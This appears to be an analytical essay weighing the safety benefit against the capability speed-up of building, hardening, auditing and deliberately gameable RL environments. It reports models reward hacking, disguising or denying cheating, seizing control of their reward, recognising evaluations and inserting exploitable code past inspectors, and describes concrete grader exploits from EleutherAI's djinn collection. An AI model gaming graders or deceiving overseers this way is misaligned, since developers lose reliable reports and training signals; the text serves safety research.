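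Two of the objections listed in the post form a dilemma. If AI companies can solve reward hacking themselves, they have strong commercial reasons to do so, and outside help adds little. If they can't, reward hacking is holding back RL, and whoever solves it speeds up AI. But in that second case the companies' models will also keep learning to cheat, so outside help does the most for safety. Researchers who want to improve safety more than they speed up AI therefore have to find problems that companies neglect.

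One comment under the post suggests one such problem, stopping a model from cheating without any outside signal that it has cheated. In the simplest version, the developer asks the model whether it hacked the task and gives a low reward if it admits it did. The commenter expects companies to neglect such methods because they will usually prefer to pay for better data or graders. These methods might also work on tasks too hard for people to check. The danger is that the model learns to deny cheating, as models in the Tencent experiment learned to disguise it.

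*The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* treats robust RL as the central problem in alignment. Nobody can write down exactly what people want, so a machine has to learn it through interaction. This learning will go wrong in places, and engineers normally correct the training and run it again. But a system competent enough to learn this way may also be able to interfere with the corrections.

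This only partly supports hardening. Even with a flawless test suite, an agent that seized control of whatever issues the reward could give itself full marks. The post concludes that if developers can only reward behaviour, there seems to be no way to remove the incentive to cheat. Pruning a Git history removes an easy exploit but doesn't prevent an agent from seizing control of the reward. The argument is mainly about systems far more capable than today's, and it favours research into other ways of training over repairs to individual environments.

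### The kinds of work compared

The following are rough judgements, since nobody has measured all three quantities for any of these kinds of work.

| Kind of work | Safety effect | Speed-up | Would it happen anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New general tasks | Little or none | Largest | Yes, vendors compete to do it |
| Hardening a developer's own tasks | Moderate, varies by model | Small at a careful developer, large at a careless one | Mostly, but sometimes late |
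| Audits that report defects | Same as hardening, if someone acts on them | Same as hardening, or less | Least likely for public collections and exploits that cost little performance |
| Tools that search for loopholes | Same as hardening, over many more tasks | Same as hardening, over many more tasks | Partly |
| Environments that train honesty | Possibly large, unproven | Small to moderate | Yes for lies that users notice |
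| Environments that train safety research skills | Indirect | Small only if the skill is narrow | Probably not |
| Deliberately gameable environments | Better knowledge of when cheating does harm | Very small | Partly |

In one general task described by Epoch AI, a model makes a pivot table of revenue by region in a copy of Excel, and the grader compares the result with a reference solution. A sound grader keeps this new environment from teaching models to cheat, but that risk wouldn't exist if the environment weren't built. The task improves safety only if it replaces a gameable one that a developer would otherwise have used.

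Selling environments also makes it hard to stay focused on safety. Environments lose value as models improve, and the newsletter andersonbcdefg gives this as a reason not to found a company that sells them. A vendor has to keep making new environments, so its work depends on which subjects customers will pay for. This could gradually turn a safety start-up into an ordinary vendor.

Hardening existing tasks has a clearer safety benefit, but it can be incomplete. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, warns that developers who fix environments as they catch models exploiting them will probably miss the exploits that are harder to catch. GRPO can then reinforce those exploits more strongly, because it gives each success a larger advantage when fewer attempts succeed. In the earlier example of 64 attempts at a bug, there were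 4 real solutions and 12 copied fixes. If one of the other 48 attempts passes through a subtle exploit that nobody has noticed, it is one of 17 successes and has an advantage of +1.66. Once someone deletes the history, so the copied fixes no longer pass, the exploit is one of five successes and its advantage rises to +3.44.

The repair cuts cheating's share of the upward push from 76% to 20%, so it is worth making. But people have missed all the cheating that training still rewards, and the share of the push from this missed cheating has grown from 6% to 20%.

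*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* recommends that safety work include auditing and securing training environments. Auditors who only report defects can choose which ones to look for, so they can focus on exploits that don't reduce performance. The developer can then drop the affected task, which stops the cheating from being rewarded but teaches the model no new skill.

Tools that search for loopholes save the most labour, and Xiaomi's hack agent shows that companies will build them without help. UK AISI's agenda points to a search that companies have less reason to do, for answers that are correct but harmful. Many tasks have more than one correct answer, so a misaligned model asked to write a program could keep choosing versions that work but leave an opening for a later attack. A grader that checks only whether the program works would pass them all, and sales figures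 won't reveal the problem because the customer's program still runs. UK AISI suggests a contest in which one model looks for harmful answers that an inspector misses, while another keeps patching the inspector. It knows of no earlier work on this question.

### Honesty and safety research as skills

BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, wants people to build environments for work that makes the world safer, such as interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), cyber defence and vaccine development. It notes that about half of the evaluations in major model releases measure general capabilities and the rest measure dangerous ones, so hardly any measure how well a model helps with this kind of work.

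BlueDot also warns builders against "general capabilities dressed up in safety language". For example, teaching a model to write better Python improves a general capability, whereas teaching it to use TransformerLens, a library for interpretability research, removes a specific obstacle to safety work.

In practice, it is hard to separate tasks that are specific to safety research from more general ones. BlueDot suggests having safety researchers spend a couple of weeks writing down every time an AI tool frustrates them, then turning the common complaints into tasks. Its three examples of likely complaints are that the model invents citations, can't trace activations through a network correctly, and needs ten exchanges to understand how a codebase is organised. Only the complaint about activations is specific to safety research. Every software company wants a model that understands codebases,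 and the complaint about citations is close to Habryka's Wikipedia example.

Before selling an environment, a builder could test whether it favours safety by training a small model in it and measuring how much the model improves at the safety task and at ordinary work. If the model improves about equally at both, the environment trains general skills, even if its subject is safety. A small model may transfer skills differently from a large one, but even a rough test would be better evidence than the environment's description.

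BlueDot thinks a developer that likes a small sample might order about 100 problems, which two people could make in a month of hard work. At the prices vendors reported to Barber and Denain, that order would bring in \$20,000 to \$200,000. If the developer likes the result, it will ask for more. A team that has resolved to work only on safety skills then has to decide whether to turn down an order for general skills.

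Environments that train honesty do less to speed up capabilities, because a model can learn to report a failed task truthfully without getting better at the task. But customers prefer honest models, so developers already have a reason to train honesty, at least where users would notice a lie. Outside researchers add more by building environments that target lies users would miss, such as a false claim that an experiment supports its conclusion.

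These environments need sound graders even more than coding tasks do, because a gameable honesty task could teach a model to seem honest rather than just to copy bug fixes. If the grader rewards admissions of failure, a model can earn reward by admitting to failures that didn't happen. If the grader can check only some of the model's claims, the model may learn which claims get checked. Artificial scenarios can also teach a model to recognise when someone is testing it, so the commenter who defended safety environments wanted developers to avoid environments that teach this.

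### Environments built to be gamed

Researchers who want to know when cheating spreads, and what stops it, need environments with loopholes they understand. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes djinn, a collection of such environments. It contains about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own flawed grader, and a secure grader checks whether a program that passed also solves the problem. The easiest exploit is to insert a particular phrase as a comment. In one of the harder ones, the grader computes the expected answers from the same inputs it passes to the submitted program, so the program can change those inputs to ones with known answers. The problem descriptions contain hints disguised as specifications, logs or error messages.

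EleutherAI first trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters in this environment, and they learned to cheat very slowly or not at all unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the flawed grader's score and the secure grader's grew about five times more slowly than the score itself. Some of that gap came from weak tests that passed buggy programs written without any attempt to cheat.

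The researchers then trained models to imitate 371 examples covering 13 types of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both succeeded about 35% of the time. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still cheated in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. The two models were about equally able to cheat, but GPT-OSS was much more likely to do it unprompted. Closing the same loophole may therefore prevent a lasting habit in one model and very little in another, and a developer can't tell how much it will prevent by counting loopholes.

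EleutherAI wants to use djinn to learn how far closing the easy loopholes limits cheating if the difficult ones stay open, which bears directly on UK AISI's worry about incomplete repairs. It also wants to test *canaries*, easily exploited problems placed in an evaluation to reveal whether a model has started to cheat. Canaries would suit a developer with hardened environments, where a reward-seeking model has little chance to reveal itself. The model earns no reward for solving them, so they don't teach it to cheat. But a model that recognises the evaluation may behave well in it.

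This research hardly speeds up AI, because a developer gains nothing from a model that has learned 26 ways to cheat. With the secure grader, djinn becomes a set of ordinary coding tasks, but 750 of them add little to what developers already have. Publishing the exploits carries a different risk, because models can learn about loopholes from documents. A published list could teach the exploits to future models unless developers keep it out of their training data.

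### Auditors inside Chinese AI companies

In November 2026, CMLKevin and Sun, who run an AI safety community in China, proposed placing auditors inside Chinese AI companies. The auditors would work with each company's alignment and safety staff to find and fix broken environments, including unreliable ones from Chinese data vendors. CMLKevin and Sun also plan to publish regular reports on the failures they find, with advice for vendors and other evaluators. They compare the project to giving drug users safety information, which reduces harm without trying to stop the activity. They say they are on good terms with several companies, whose employees often take their courses.

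If the estimate of five to ten alignment staff at each main company is right, the six largest Chinese developers have 30 to 60 in total. A team of five auditors would then increase one company's safety staff by 50% to 100%. Auditors inside the company could also read the model's attempts, which outsiders rarely see.

The proposal doesn't discuss how much the auditors would help the companies build more capable models. Suppose that loopholes waste a fifth of the computing a company uses for training, and the auditors cut that to a tenth. The company would then get 12.5% more useful training from the same computers, which would bring its next model forward by about two weeks under the earlier rule of thumb for computing power. A fifth is a pessimistic guess, and the company's engineers might have made some of the repairs themselves. Two weeks is about 8% of 80,000 Hours' estimate of the gap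 between the best Chinese and American models.

This is a harder case than auditing a careful American developer. When a company neglects its environments, the auditors are responsible for more of the safety gain, but also for more of the speed-up. Which is larger depends on how much learning to cheat harms these models. Learning to cheat did not make Kimi K2.5 more misaligned in general, and EleutherAI's Qwen models were slow to learn it.

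The auditors could do more for safety relative to capabilities by letting the company's engineers handle faults that crash a training run or lower test scores. They could instead look for exploits that don't lower the scores, check environments before training starts, and test finished models with canaries. They could also recommend inoculation prompting.

An embedded team may find it hard to keep to such a plan. The pressure to put capabilities first, which CMLKevin and Sun themselves describe, could lead a company to treat the auditors as free engineers. Auditors who depend on the company's goodwill for access may also hesitate to publish anything that would embarrass it. So before anyone pays for the project, the auditors and the company should agree in writing which attempts the auditors can read, which defects they look for first and what they may publish.

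The project looks worthwhile with those terms, because few people have both the contacts and the interest to do it, and they would probably achieve less by repairing environments for a company that already employs many engineers to do so. Without the terms, the project could easily become unpaid help with capabilities.

### When the work is worth a safety researcher's time

Building new general tasks is rarely a good use of a safety researcher's time. The exception would be if a developer was about to train on gameable tasks and had no other source of sound ones, which is unlikely while so many vendors compete. People who welcome faster automation, such as the founders of Mechanize, would reject this conclusion.

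Hardening is worth doing for someone who can read a model's attempts and get repairs made before training starts, especially where the exploit does little harm to the product. Some safety researchers dispute even this. According to *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, they think most reward hacking has little to do with severe misalignment and would rather study *scheming*, in which a model deceives people to pursue its own aims. One reader replied that the two overlap, because as developers add checks to catch cheating, models that still cheat have to get round them, sometimes by deception. That seems right for exploits that involve hiding something, but much less so for a model that passes because the tests are weak.

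People without access to a developer's systems can do more by auditing public collections of environments or by building tools that search for flaws that don't show up in the product. An audit is worth the time if somebody is prepared to repair or withdraw the faulty tasks. A search tool helps safety only if it finds exploits that developers' own tools miss. Otherwise, it just saves developers money.

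Environments for honesty or safety research are the most disputed. *What Makes an AI Startup “Net Positive” for Safety?* describes founders getting opposite verdicts from different people, and sometimes from the same person. Critics tell founders who build evaluations that they are "doing the homework for the labs", and tell founders who automate research that this is just capabilities work. These verdicts cover whole categories of work, but Habryka and the commenter who disagreed with him could probably settle some of their differences by examining particular environments. The work is worth doing if the skill being trained carries over very little to ordinary tasks, the grader is hard to fool, and the developer wouldn't have bought a similar environment anyway for the sake of its image.

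Deliberately gameable environments are the safest choice for a researcher who worries about speeding up AI. However, outsiders may not be able to learn enough from them, because many of the most useful experiments need RL on a scale that only large developers can afford. EleutherAI's slow progress with Qwen illustrates the difficulty, although Jose and Stastny got clear results from an open model. The work is worth doing when the model is capable enough to find the exploits and the experiment could change what developers do, for example by showing which loopholes they must close before training.

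The answer also depends on who would do the work. The commenter who defended safety environments thought people with a deep understanding of AI risk should advise such projects and leave most of the building to others. A good software engineer who is new to alignment gives up less by spending a year on graders than a researcher who could spend it on a problem no company is working on.
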